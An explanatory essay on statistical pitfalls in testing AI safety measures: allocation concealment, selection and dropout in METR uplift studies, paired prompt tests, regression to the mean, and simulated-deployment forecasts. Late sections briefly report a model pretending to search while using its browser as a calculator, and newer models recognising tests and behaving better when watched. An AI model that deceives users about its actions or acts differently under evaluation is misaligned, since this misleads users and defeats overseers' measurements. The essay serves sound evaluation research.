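Kenneth Schulz and colleagues (1995), in *Empirical Evidence of Bias*, compared 250 trials from 33 meta-analyses of treatments in pregnancy and childbirth. A meta-analysis pools trials of the same question, so they could compare well and badly concealed tests of similar treatments. They measured benefit by the odds ratio, which is the odds of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the odds without it. Trials with inadequate concealment exaggerated the benefit by 41%, and trials with unclear reports of concealment by 30%. If half of untreated patients had a bad outcome, a 41% exaggeration would make a useless treatment appear to cut the rate from 50% to 37%.

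Nobody assigned the trials to good or bad concealment at random, so this comparison could also suffer from selection bias. Researchers who conceal allocation carelessly may be careless about other things too. Schulz and colleagues adjusted for several other aspects of trial quality, but later, larger collections of trials showed smaller differences. Jelena Savović and colleagues (2012) combined 1,973 trials from 234 meta-analyses and estimated that inadequate or unclear concealment exaggerated treatment effects by about 7% on average.

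The size of the bias depends on the kind of outcome. Lesley Wood and colleagues (2008) examined 146 meta-analyses and found that poorly concealed trials exaggerated the benefit by 31% when the outcome was a matter of judgement. For objective outcomes such as death, the figure was 9%, and the confidence interval included zero. This doesn't quite fit the usual explanation that doctors steer healthier patients into the treated group, because that should affect deaths as well. Some of the bias attributed to poor concealment may instead come from assessors who knew who had been treated. Both poor concealment and unblinded assessment are concerns in testing AI safety measures, since whether a reply is unsafe is usually a matter of judgement.

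### What a good guesser can do

Hiding the assignment list doesn't help much if people can work out what is on it. Many trials randomise in blocks to keep the groups the same size. In a block of four, two cases get the measure and two don't, in random order. Anyone who knows the block size and has seen the first three assignments knows the fourth.

In 1957 the statisticians David Blackwell and Joseph Hodges worked out how much an investigator could bias a trial by guessing the next assignment. *The impact of selection bias in randomized multi-arm parallel group clinical trials* (Uschner, Hilgers and Heussen, 2018) describes their model. The investigator favours one treatment, perhaps unconsciously, and sees each past assignment before choosing the next patient. The investigator guesses that the next assignment will be whichever treatment has been assigned less often so far. If that is the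 favoured treatment, the investigator enrols a patient with a better outlook than usual, and otherwise one with a worse outlook. When the treatments have been assigned equally often, the investigator has no basis for a guess.

For a block of four, the guesser's chances are:

- The first guess is a coin toss, so it is right with probability 1/2.
- After one assignment, two of the three remaining places belong to the other group, so the second guess is right with probability 2/3.
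- The first two assignments match with probability 1/3, in which case the third is certain. Otherwise it is a coin toss. The chance of being right is 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3.
- The fourth guess is always right.

The expected number of correct guesses is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3} + 1 = \tfrac{17}{6} \approx 2.83,$$

or 71% of the total. *Risk of selection bias in randomised trials* gives a success rate of 83% when the groups differ by one patient. That is the average of the second guess (2/3) and the fourth (1), the two points at which the difference is always one.

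Now suppose that the guesser can raise or lower each case's expected outcome by 10 percentage points by choosing which case to enter. A correct guess helps the favoured group by 10 points and a wrong one hurts it by 10. Over a block, the guesser is right 17/6 times and wrong 7/6 times, a surplus of 10/6. Each group has two cases, so the difference between the group averages is

$$\frac{10 \times (17/6 - 7/6)}{2} \approx 8.3 \text{ points}.$$

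A measure that does nothing would therefore appear to have an effect of 8.3 points. As with the selection bias in the thousand conversations, adding more blocks won't reduce this error.

The same arithmetic works for other ways of assigning 100 cases:

| How the order is made | Expected correct guesses out of 100 | Apparent effect of a useless measure |
|---|---|---|
| Strict alternation from a random start | 99.5 | 19.8 points |
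| Blocks of two | 75.0 | 10.0 points |
| Blocks of four | 70.8 | 8.3 points |
| Blocks of ten | 65.3 | 6.1 points |
| Coin toss, but a lead of two forces the next assignment | 62.3 | 4.9 points |
| One block of 100 | 55.8 | 2.3 points |
| Coin toss until one group has 50 cases, then all the rest to the other | 54.0 | 1.6 points |
| Coin toss for every case | 50.0 | 0 |

Blackwell and Hodges proved that, if both groups must end up the same size, the second-last design gives the best guesser the fewest correct guesses. But it can end in a long run of the same assignment, which is a problem if cases change over time. The design that forces an assignment only when one group is two ahead belongs to a family that Berger and colleagues prefer to blocks. It keeps the groups as close in size as blocks of four do, but its assignments are harder to guess.

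Another common remedy is to vary the block size at random and keep the sizes secret, as *Blocked Randomization with Randomly Selected Block Sizes* recommends. This helps somewhat, but Berger and colleagues point out that such sequences are still quite predictable. Someone who doesn't know where a block ends can still guess that the next assignment will be to whichever group has had fewer so far.

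### A red-team test with a visible history

Suppose a company tests a new filter by having a red team, a group of people who try to make a model misbehave, write attacks one at a time. A script sends each attack to the filtered or the unfiltered model in blocks of four, and a dashboard lists the earlier assignments. An average attack succeeds 40% of the time, but every tester has some weaker ideas that would succeed 30% of the time and some stronger ones that would succeed 50%.

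A tester who believes in the filter and sees that it is probably due next may unintentionally choose a weaker attack. If every tester did this using the best guessing strategy, a filter that did nothing would appear to reduce the attack success rate from 44.2% to 35.8%. With 1,000 attacks, this difference would typically pass a standard significance test.

The bias could also go the other way. Testers often take pride in breaking things, and some are paid for each success. If they saved their best attacks for the filter, a filter that really reduced successes by 8.3 points would look useless.

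This is a worst case, because few testers would track the blocks so diligently or control the quality of their attacks so well. The company can easily prevent this bias by collecting all the attacks before the script assigns any of them. If testers need to work live, the server can randomly assign each attack after it arrives, independently of earlier assignments, so that testers can't use the dashboard to predict the next one.

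Clinical trials rarely use a plain coin toss, because it can leave a small trial with groups of quite different sizes. This hardly matters in a test with 1,000 attacks, where a split of 520 to 480 increases the variance of the estimate by less than 0.2% compared with an even split. I expect most software tests have little reason to randomise in blocks, which keep the group sizes close to equal.

### Tasks that never reached the draw

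Concealing the next assignment doesn't prevent people from staying out of a test because they dislike one of the two possible assignments. Two experiments by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, show how this can happen. They tested whether AI tools make programmers faster, but people could also stay out of a test of a safety measure they find irritating.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the first experiment. Sixteen developers listed real tasks from software projects they knew well and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% before they started, but across 246 completed tasks it increased their time by 19% (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).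 The raw averages differed by 34%, partly because the tasks with AI happened to be harder. The researchers could correct for this imbalance because they had collected the forecasts before the draw.

Even with random assignment, Becker and colleagues worried that heavy users of AI might decline to join a study that would take it away for half their tasks. Nobody gave this reason during recruitment, but one participant said afterwards that it would probably stop them from taking part again.

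METR's second experiment, which began in August 2025, had 57 developers, 10 of them from the first experiment, and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, concluded that its results were unreliable. Recruitment had become harder, and between 30% and 50% of the developers surveyed said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. METR had also reduced the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers choosier.

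Among the returning developers, AI changed the time per task by −18%, with an interval from −38% to +9%. Among the new recruits, the change was −4%, with an interval from −15% to +9%. A negative number means that AI saved time, but both intervals include zero. The first study's +19% covers all 16 original developers, while the −18% covers only the 10 who were willing to come back, so the difference between the two figures does not by itself show that AI improved enormously within a year.

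METR (2026) thinks these estimates probably understate the time AI saves, because the missing developers and tasks are those with the highest expected savings. In symbols, let $S = 1$ for tasks that entered the experiment. The coin toss allows a fair estimate of

$$E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid S = 1],$$

but this can differ from the average over all the developers' work. Suppose AI saves 4% on the tasks that developers submit and 50% on the tasks they withhold. If they withhold tasks that make up a fifth of their working time, the overall saving is 13%.

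This explanation is plausible, but it relies on developers knowing which tasks AI would speed up. In the first experiment they were badly wrong about the average effect, and after finishing they still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. They might still be able to tell which tasks suit AI better than others, and the data from the second experiment weakly support this. By one estimate, AI reduced completion time by 12% on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour, compared with 5% on the rest, but the analyst chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a large gap. METR considers it likely that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

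A filter test could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a company asks customers to volunteer conversations for a trial in which half will go through a stricter filter. Security researchers whose legitimate work often trips filters have good reason to withhold those conversations. The trial would then underestimate how much useful work the filter blocks, even with flawless randomisation. A record of the eligible conversations that customers withheld would at least show what kinds were missing.

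### Cases that disappear after the draw

Dropout is a more serious problem when it depends on the assignment, because it biases the comparison even among the cases that entered the test. In METR's second experiment, some developers were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them.

Suppose that each group has ten tasks. Without AI, eight take an hour and two take ten hours, for an average of 2.8 hours. AI halves the time each task takes, so the average with AI is 1.4 hours. If the developers without AI give up on the two long tasks, their average falls to one hour. AI then appears to make tasks take 40% longer, even though it halves the time for every task.

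In general, let $R(1)$ and $R(0)$ show whether a case would stay to the end with and without the measure. An analyst who uses only the completed cases compares

$$E[Y(1) \mid R(1)=1] - E[Y(0) \mid R(0)=1].$$

These averages can describe different kinds of case, even though the original groups were alike.

The first METR experiment had less of this problem. Developers failed to complete seven tasks without AI and six with it, although they had promised to finish everything. Among developers who completed all their tasks, tasks still took 21% longer with AI. Developers also dropped another 24 tasks, 11 of them because they proved too hard. That reason is a little worrying, since a task may be too hard only without AI. Becker and colleagues reviewed the dropped tasks and asked the developers about them, and found no sign that the assignments had led developers to drop them.

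Dropout can also make a safety measure look more effective than it is. In the earlier example, the usual model fails in 7.6% of 1,000 conversations. Adding a warning might have no effect on the model's replies but drive away half of the 200 high-risk users before they get the reply that reviewers would have judged. That would leave 900 conversations, with 46 expected failures. The failure rate would fall to 5.1%, so the warning would seem to prevent a third of failures.

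Evaluators often deal with dropout by keeping every case in the group it was randomly assigned to. Here that isn't enough, because they also need an outcome for the 100 users who left. The failure rate with the warning is 4.6% if none of those conversations counts as a failure and 14.6% if all of them do. The true rate depends on what happened to those users after they closed the window, and evaluators can't tell from the log whether the warning helped them or just sent them elsewhere.

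### Control groups that use AI anyway

METR's experiments are human uplift studies, which measure how much access to AI improves people's performance. Some of these studies test whether a model would help an attacker, and developers use the results to decide what safeguards the model needs. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 practitioners in July and August 2025. The practitioners discussed 16 studies, 15 of them randomised, with a median of 110 participants.

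Selection bias can enter a randomised test through recruitment. Researchers can't recruit bioterrorists, so they use students or professionals with different motives and skills. One interviewee studied legal work with law students because practising lawyers cost too much. Researchers sometimes choose a narrower group of participants who are more likely to stay, which reduces dropout but makes the sample less representative. To correct for the dropout that still occurs, the interviewees suggested giving more weight to remaining participants who resemble those who left. This works only if the recorded features capture why people leave, which is the ignorability condition again.

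The practitioners also worried about people in the control group using AI despite the rules. "I expect cheating to be much more salient in LLM uplift studies," one said, comparing them with drug trials, where patients usually can't get the drug elsewhere. In METR's first experiment, screen recordings showed AI use in 3 of 54 tasks where it was prohibited, and at least one appeared to be an accident.

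Suppose a model raises the share of novices who can complete a dangerous laboratory task from 20% to 40%. If 30% of the control group secretly use a similar model and gain as much from it, the control group's success rate rises to 26%. The measured uplift is then 14 points instead of 20, so the model looks safer than it is.

Some interviewees proposed monitoring the control group and removing those who break the rules, or offering an amnesty so that people admit it. But removing people after random assignment is another form of dropout. If the 30% who cheated were struggling and would have had a 6% chance of success without AI, the remaining 70% would have a 26% chance. Removing the cheats would then leave the estimate unchanged at 14 points. The interviewees also suggested blocking AI sites or lending participants restricted laptops, which avoids this problem by preventing the cheating.

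### Redesigning the experiment

After the second experiment, METR proposed several ways to continue its research, including shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay. These should lead more people to take part and follow the rules, but they cost more per hour and can't cover the full range of a developer's work.

Another option is to randomise developers rather than tasks, so that each person uses AI for all their tasks or for none. Developers would then have less reason to pick particular tasks for the study. But anyone assigned to work without AI would have to give it up completely, so even more developers might refuse to join. The estimate would also be less precise, because differences between developers would no longer cancel out if each person worked only with AI or only without it.

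METR could also gather evidence without running an experiment. Logs of ordinary AI use are plentiful and easy to collect, but people choose when to use AI, which brings back the original selection problem. Questionnaires can reach people who would never give up AI for a study. METR later surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimates put the change in the value of their work from using AI at 1.4 to 2 times. The developers in the first experiment badly misjudged their own speed, so these estimates may also be unreliable, and METR (2026) describes surveys as a "flawed but useful complement" to other evidence. Tests of AI agents working alone avoid the need for human volunteers, but they don't measure how much the agents help people.

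The remaining proposal was to give everyone the same task, so that participants could not withhold any. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot of this design. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. They were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the performance that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

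Nobody in the pilot had to work without AI, so people who rely on it had less reason to stay away or drop out. But this meant METR could not compare working with AI to working without it, and the result covers only one task, which METR chose.

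## Does running every prompt with and without the measure solve the problem?

An evaluator can run a paired test by sending each prompt to the usual model and, in a fresh conversation, to the safer model, then comparing the two replies. METR's developers could do each task only once, with AI or without it, because they couldn't unlearn the solution. A paired test records both potential outcomes of every prompt, so the evaluator doesn't have to assign prompts to one model or the other, and the selection-bias term from the thousand conversations disappears. But the evaluator still has to choose the prompts, and that choice alone can make a useless measure appear to prevent more than half of all failures.

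The closest equivalent in medicine is a trial like Senn's bedwetting example, in which every patient took both the drug and the placebo. But patients change from one fortnight to the next, and a drug's effects can linger. A model has no such history when it starts a new conversation, as long as the evaluator turns off its memory of earlier chats. Running both versions in the same week also guards against an unannounced change to the service affecting only one of them.

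### How precise is a paired test?

A model can answer a prompt well once and badly the next time, so evaluators often collect several replies. Suppose each of $n$ prompts gets $K$ replies with the measure and $K$ without. For prompt $i$, let $d_i$ be the share of replies that fail with the measure minus the share that fail without it. The estimated effect is the average of these differences. Its standard error, the typical size of its random error, depends on how widely they scatter:

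$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (d_i - \hat\tau)^2}{n(n-1)}}.$$

They scatter partly because the measure helps some prompts more than others and partly because of luck in individual replies. If $p_i(1)$ and $p_i(0)$ are the probabilities that a reply to prompt $i$ fails with and without the measure, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(d_i) = \mathrm{Var}\big(p_i(1)-p_i(0)\big) + \frac{1}{K}\,E\big[p_i(1)(1-p_i(1)) + p_i(0)(1-p_i(0))\big].$$

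Collecting more replies per prompt shrinks only the last term. In the thousand-conversation example, where the safer model cuts the failure rate from 7.6% to 3.8%, the standard errors in percentage points would be:

| Replies per prompt from each model | Both models answer the same 1,000 prompts | Each model answers its own random 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
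| 100 | 0.20 | 0.41 |

With one reply per prompt, pairing hardly improves precision, because most of the noise comes from random variation in the replies. With ten or more replies per prompt, it helps considerably, because neither model is given a harder set of prompts than the other. Even with unlimited replies, the paired error would stay near 0.18 points, because another thousand prompts would contain a different number of high-risk ones. An evaluator who cares only about these particular prompts can ignore this remaining error.

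The formula for the standard error also assumes that the prompts are unrelated to each other. Suppose the evaluator wrote only 100 scenarios and had a model paraphrase each of them into ten prompts. Ten paraphrases of one high-risk scenario provide much less information than ten separate scenarios. The analyst should therefore add up the deviations within each cluster $c$ of related prompts before squaring them:

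$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_{i \in c} (d_i - \hat\tau)\Big)^2}.$$

With ten replies per prompt, this gives about 0.64 points. An analyst who treated the paraphrases as unrelated would report 0.35.

### A paired test of three scaffolds

A scaffold is a program built around a model to manage its work. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested whether three common scaffolds change how safely models answer. One of them is itself a safety measure, in which a second copy of the model checks each draft answer for unsafe, biased or false content and can ask for one revision. Another, ReAct, lets the model alternate between reasoning and using simple tools such as a calculator. The third, map-reduce, breaks a question into parts, sends them to separate calls of the model and combines the results.

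The design was to run all cases under all conditions. Six models answered 2,617 test cases directly and through each scaffold. That made 62,808 replies, of which Gringras analysed 60,112.

Pairing doesn't stop a researcher from trying many analyses and reporting the most striking one, so Gringras publicly registered the hypotheses, scoring rules and main analysis before collecting the data, and later listed the departures from that plan. Pairing also doesn't stop a judge from favouring one scaffold, so software removed traces of the scaffolds before an AI judge scored the replies. Only about a fifth of the replies needed a judge, because a program could check the multiple-choice answers against a key. Gringras calculated confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling whole cases, with all their replies, to account for correlation between replies to the same case.

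Models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time without a scaffold and 68.6% of the time with map-reduce, a fall of 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1). ReAct and the critic each lowered the rate by 0.8 points, well within the two-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for differences too small to matter. The critic, a second copy of the model asked to look for unsafe answers, therefore did not make answers safer overall, but it did help by 2.1 points on a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

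Since the same models answered the same cases, we can be fairly confident that the scaffolds caused these changes in the scores, but it is less clear that they changed safety. When map-reduce split up a multiple-choice question, it usually left the answer options out of most of the separate calls. Its scores may therefore have fallen more because the questions were incomplete than because the models became less safe. In another experiment, on 220 matched questions, Gringras found that switching between multiple-choice and open-ended formats moved most scores by about 5 to 20 points.

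A pair can also lose one of its two answers, which brings back the dropout problem. On multiple-choice questions, software couldn't read 3.4% of the answers that Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave through ReAct, compared with 1.0% of its direct answers. ReAct lowered Gemini's score by 1.6 points if unreadable answers count as unsafe, but raised it by 0.6 points if the analyst leaves them out.

The overall 7.3-point fall in scores also depends on the mix of questions in the test. Map-reduce lowered scores by 19.3 points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into common false beliefs, but raised them on a test of needless refusals. TruthfulQA supplied 817 of the 2,617 cases. With half as many TruthfulQA cases, the overall fall would have been about 5 points. Results also varied between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by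 16.8 points and raised that of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8.

### Prompts that failed last time

Gringras took most of the questions from existing benchmarks. A team that has just built a new filter is more likely to try it on prompts that went wrong. Suppose the usual model fails 10% of the time on each of 900 prompts and 80% of the time on each of another 100. The team runs all 1,000 once and keeps the ones that fail, which should be about 90 + 80 = 170. It then adds a filter that does nothing and runs the 170 again. The expected number of failures is

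$$90 \times 0.1 + 80 \times 0.8 = 73,$$

or 43%. All 170 prompts failed the first time, so the filter appears to have removed 57% of the failures.

This is regression to the mean, which Francis Galton described in the 1880s after noticing that very tall parents tend to have children who are less tall than they are. More than half of the 170 prompts are ones that the model usually handles well but happened to get wrong once. In general, if $p$ is a prompt's probability of failure and $\bar p$ is its average, the selected prompts fail on the second run at an expected rate of

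$$\frac{E[p^2]}{E[p]} = \bar p + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\bar p}.$$

In this example, the failure rate falls from 100% to 0.17 + 0.26 = 0.43, or 43%. If all prompts were equally difficult, it would fall to 17%. It would stay at 100% only if every prompt either always failed or never did. Keeping only prompts that failed twice in a row reduces the problem, but the useless filter would still appear to remove 29% of failures.

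The team can remove this error by rerunning the old version on the selected prompts and ignoring the replies used to select them. Both versions then fail 43% of the time.

Rerunning the old version doesn't help if the selection has picked out its lasting weaknesses. Suppose the old model is weak on 100 prompts about eating disorders and the new one on 100 prompts about medication. Each fails 80% of the time on its weak topic and 10% of the time on everything else, so both fail on 17% of the full 1,000. The team keeps the 170 prompts that the old model failed and then reruns both models:

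| Selected prompts | Number | Old model fails again | New model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders | 80 | 64 | 8 |
| Medication | 10 | 1 | 8 |
| Other | 80 | 8 | 8 |
| All | 170 | 73 (43%) | 24 (14%) |

The new model seems to have eliminated two-thirds of the failures, but replacing the old model with it would not change the overall failure rate. If the team had selected prompts that the new model failed, the same comparison would have made the new model seem to fail three times as often as the old one.

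The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document OpenAI published with that model, describes a real example. One test used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) that attacking models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused fewer of them than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI writes that it expected this because of how it had made the prompts.

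### How large was the gap in October 2025?

OpenAI tested the October 2025 update to GPT-5 Instant on conversations chosen to draw out bad replies, and the results give a rough idea of how much the choice of prompts can matter. The addendum to the GPT-5 system card says that OpenAI also ran the August version on the two new test sets, which cover mental health and emotional reliance on AI. If those scores come from fresh replies, regression to the mean can't explain the improvement, but the August version's consistent weaknesses on the chosen prompts still could.

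| Type of conversation | Test failures, August version | Test failures, October version | Fall on test set | Estimated fall in production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 72.7% | 7.4% | 90% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 49.3% | 2.4% | 95% | 80% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% | 9% | 61% | 65% |

For psychosis and mania, the test suggests that one in ten of the earlier failures remained, while the production estimate suggests about one in three. For emotional reliance, the test suggests one in twenty and the production estimate one in five.

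Self-harm doesn't fit this pattern, and there are several possible reasons. The August version already handled 77% of those test conversations acceptably, so the set may have been aimed less closely at that version's weaknesses. The production figure also includes the effect of other safeguards that OpenAI introduced around the same time. The result also depends on the test set. On the addendum's two older self-harm sets, failures fell by only 47% for users who express an intention to harm themselves and 44% for requests for instructions.

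The test sets exaggerated the improvement most where the August version had failed most often, as one would expect if the selection had targeted its weaknesses. But three types of conversation are too few to establish this, and errors by the automated graders could produce a similar gap. Suppose the update removes 90% of failures everywhere, and a grader catches every bad reply but also flags 3% of good ones. On a test set where true failures fall from 73% to 7.3%, the measured fall would be 86%. In ordinary traffic, where they fall from 10% to 1%, it would be only 69%, because false alarms make up most of what the grader flags after the update.

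The populations differ as well. OpenAI's production estimate for mental health covers only "challenging" conversations, which are also a selected sample. The estimate also compares different periods, and other things besides the model may have changed between them. There is also no undisputed standard for grading replies. Clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies from the new model than from GPT-4o, but GPT-4o is older than the August version, so this comparison doesn't show which of the other figures is right.

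### Choosing prompts without favouring either version

The simplest remedy is to use fresh prompts. A team can finish the measure first, then write or sample new prompts without looking at how either version answers them. If it wants difficult prompts, it can define the topics in advance and take every prompt that fits them. A weaker precaution is to hold back some of the old model's failures during development. This shows whether the new version has merely learned particular prompts, but the held-back prompts were still chosen because the old model failed on them. The jailbreak test for GPT-6 Astra has a similar limitation. Half of its prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to make training data, but that attacker was also trying to defeat earlier models.

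A team can also use a third model to select the difficult prompts. In the example with two weak topics, suppose the third model is weak on another 100 prompts, about gambling. If the team keeps the 170 prompts that this model fails, the old and new models each fail on 14% of them, so the comparison correctly shows a tie. But if the third model shares the old one's weakness on eating disorders, the whole bias returns. This is a risk when one company has trained the third model and the old one on similar data.

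To learn how a measure will perform for users, the evaluator needs prompts like those users send. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested a way to do this at OpenAI. They drew ChatGPT conversations at random, removed the last reply and had the new model write another. An automated grader counted the failures, and after the release the researchers compared this forecast with what happened in production.

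They also checked how well OpenAI's usual test of "challenging prompts" predicted the changes. These prompts come from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. The comparison covered nine kinds of forbidden content and three changes of model, or 27 predictions in all. Four of them show how much the results could differ:

| Content and change of model | Failures on challenging prompts | Simulated failures per 100,000 replies | Production failures per 100,000 replies |
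|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 15.9% → 2.1% | 37.9 → 27.6 | 38.0 → 17.8 |
| Self-harm, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 4.7% → 1.3% | 6.2 → 5.5 | 5.0 → 3.7 |
| Violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 2.1% → 2.9% | 26.2 → 15.9 | 24.9 → 15.9 |
| Sexual content, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 6.6% → 3.9% | 56.2 → 37.8 | 53.0 → 88.7 |

In 13 of the 27 cases, the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the challenging prompts predicted 7. Three of the six changes that the challenging prompts missed involved extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change there. Across all 27 cases the gap was smaller, with the simulation right in 20 and the challenging prompts right in 16.

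For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues also forecast misbehaviour such as deceiving users, which brought the total to 20 categories. Overall, the simulation's forecasts were no better than assuming that nothing would change. The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the true figure was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which better engineering could reduce.

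Even a random sample of conversations leaves some users out. The researchers used only conversations from people who let OpenAI train on their data, and excluded business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. Failures also had to be common enough to turn up in the sample. In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of this research, OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Evaluators could oversample risky conversations and then weight the results by the known probability of selection, as with propensity scores. Until they do, they still need deliberately chosen prompts to find rare but severe failures.

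### What OpenAI's 2026 system cards report

The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports results for both challenging prompts and representative prompts, which OpenAI had piloted for GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5.5 failed on 17.8% of the challenging prompts about harassment, but OpenAI estimated that 0.056% of its replies in ordinary conversations would break the harassment policy. The first rate is about 300 times the second. GPT-5.5 also seemed to do worse than its predecessor on challenging prompts about hate, passing 86.8% compared with 94.3%, but OpenAI traced the drop to requests for translations of hateful text, which its policies allow the model to provide.

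OpenAI warned that some of the GPT-5.5 estimates were significantly biased, because simulating the old model didn't always reproduce its known production rates. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it therefore simulated both the old and the new model and compared the results. Errors that affect both models equally then cancel out, as they do when a team reruns the old model on selected prompts. From this comparison, OpenAI predicted that forbidden sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that bad mental-health replies would fall by about 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%. The only change OpenAI noted on the challenging prompts was in a different category, gore. OpenAI tested each category at the 10% significance level without correcting for the number of tests, so one of the two predicted changes could easily be due to chance.

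Later cards did not consistently follow this practice. For forbidden content, the GPT-6 Astra card of September 2026 reported only challenging prompts. It did use simulation, but to estimate how often the model misbehaves in coding work for OpenAI's own staff. In October, the safe-completion sections of the *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) update and the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also listed challenging prompts but no representative ones.

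If a new model recognises more tests than the old one and behaves better when it does, a paired test will show an improvement that users never see. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) raises this difficulty. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing when someone was testing it. Using real conversations in the test reduces this risk. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2, when asked, identified at least 98.9% of the material from conventional tests as a test, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

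### What nobody can run twice

Replacing the replies in a long conversation is harder than replacing a single reply because, as with ChatGPT's router, each reply affects what the user writes next. If an evaluator replays the user's original messages to the new model, those messages respond to the old model's replies rather than the new model's. Replacing only the last reply avoids this, but the new model then continues a conversation that the old one has shaped.

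Replacing only the last reply in each conversation can hide part of a measure's benefit. Suppose 10% of long conversations with the old model become delusional or desperate, and its last reply fails in 40% of those and 2% of the rest, or 5.8% overall. If the new model halves both rates, replacing the last reply gives a failure rate of 2.9%. But if the new model's earlier replies would also have kept half of the troubled conversations from becoming delusional or desperate, its failure rate in real use would be about 2.0%. The replay can also make a model look better than it would be in real use, if the model answers crises better but leads more people into them.

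For ordinary chats, the distortion may be modest. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue conversations that users had begun with GPT-5.2, and compared the results with GPT-5.4's continuations of its own conversations. They calculate that, in a perfect simulated environment, their largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. In early trials, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts. These results are reassuring about the average conversation, but less so about the rare ones that go wrong over several hours.

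Agents that act on computers cause a different problem because one run can change the system for the next, for example by deleting a file. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a language model imitate the tools' responses in coding tasks. When that model had access to the original code and records of earlier tool use, another model shown pairs of real and simulated runs did no better than chance at picking the real one.

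Pairing is least useful for measures meant to change what people do. A warning might persuade someone to call a friend, rephrase the question or switch to another chatbot. An evaluator can't both show a person the warning and withhold it at the same moment, so they have to compare people who saw it with people who did not. Simulated users can replace real ones only if they react as real people would.

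## What can be learned when a fixed rule decides which cases get the measure?

A deployed service often uses a fixed rule to decide who sees a warning or gets a safer model. For example, a classifier gives each message a risk score between 0 and 1, and the service applies the measure when the score reaches a cutoff such as 0.70.

The score alone determines which messages get the measure: $A = 1$ if $S \ge c$, and $A = 0$ otherwise. If the log records the score, there is no hidden confounder, but there is also no overlap, because messages with the same score always get the same treatment.

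### Comparing cases at the cutoff

A message that scores 0.701 gets the measure and one that scores 0.699 doesn't, though they are probably about equally risky. In 1960 the psychologists Donald Thistlethwaite and Donald Campbell turned this observation into a method, regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above a cutoff with cases just below it. It estimates the average effect at the cutoff:

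$$E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid S=c] = \lim_{s \downarrow c} E[Y \mid S=s] - \lim_{s \uparrow c} E[Y \mid S=s].$$

The equation holds if the average of each potential outcome changes smoothly with the score at $c$. Failure rates can rise with risk, however steeply, provided that they would not have jumped at 0.70 without the measure. If reviewers sort replies into categories such as "safe", "evasive" and "harmful", an average has no clear meaning. *Causal Inference for Qualitative Outcomes* (2025) therefore applies the smoothness condition to the probability of each category.

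Suppose messages with a risk score above 0.70 go to a safer model. The usual model fails on 20% of messages at a score of 0.70, and its failure rate rises by one point for every 0.01 of score. The safer model halves the failure rate at every score, so the true effect at the cutoff is −10 points. If scores are evenly spread, an analyst who compares all messages between 0.65 and 0.70 with all those between 0.70 and 0.75 will find failure rates of 17.5% and 11.25%. The apparent effect is only −6.25 points, because the treated messages were riskier. Narrowing the window to 0.01 on each side gives −9.25 points but leaves a fifth of the data. Analysts usually fit a straight line on each side instead, with more weight on the cases nearest the cutoff, and measure the gap between the lines at the cutoff, which in this example gives the correct −10 points.

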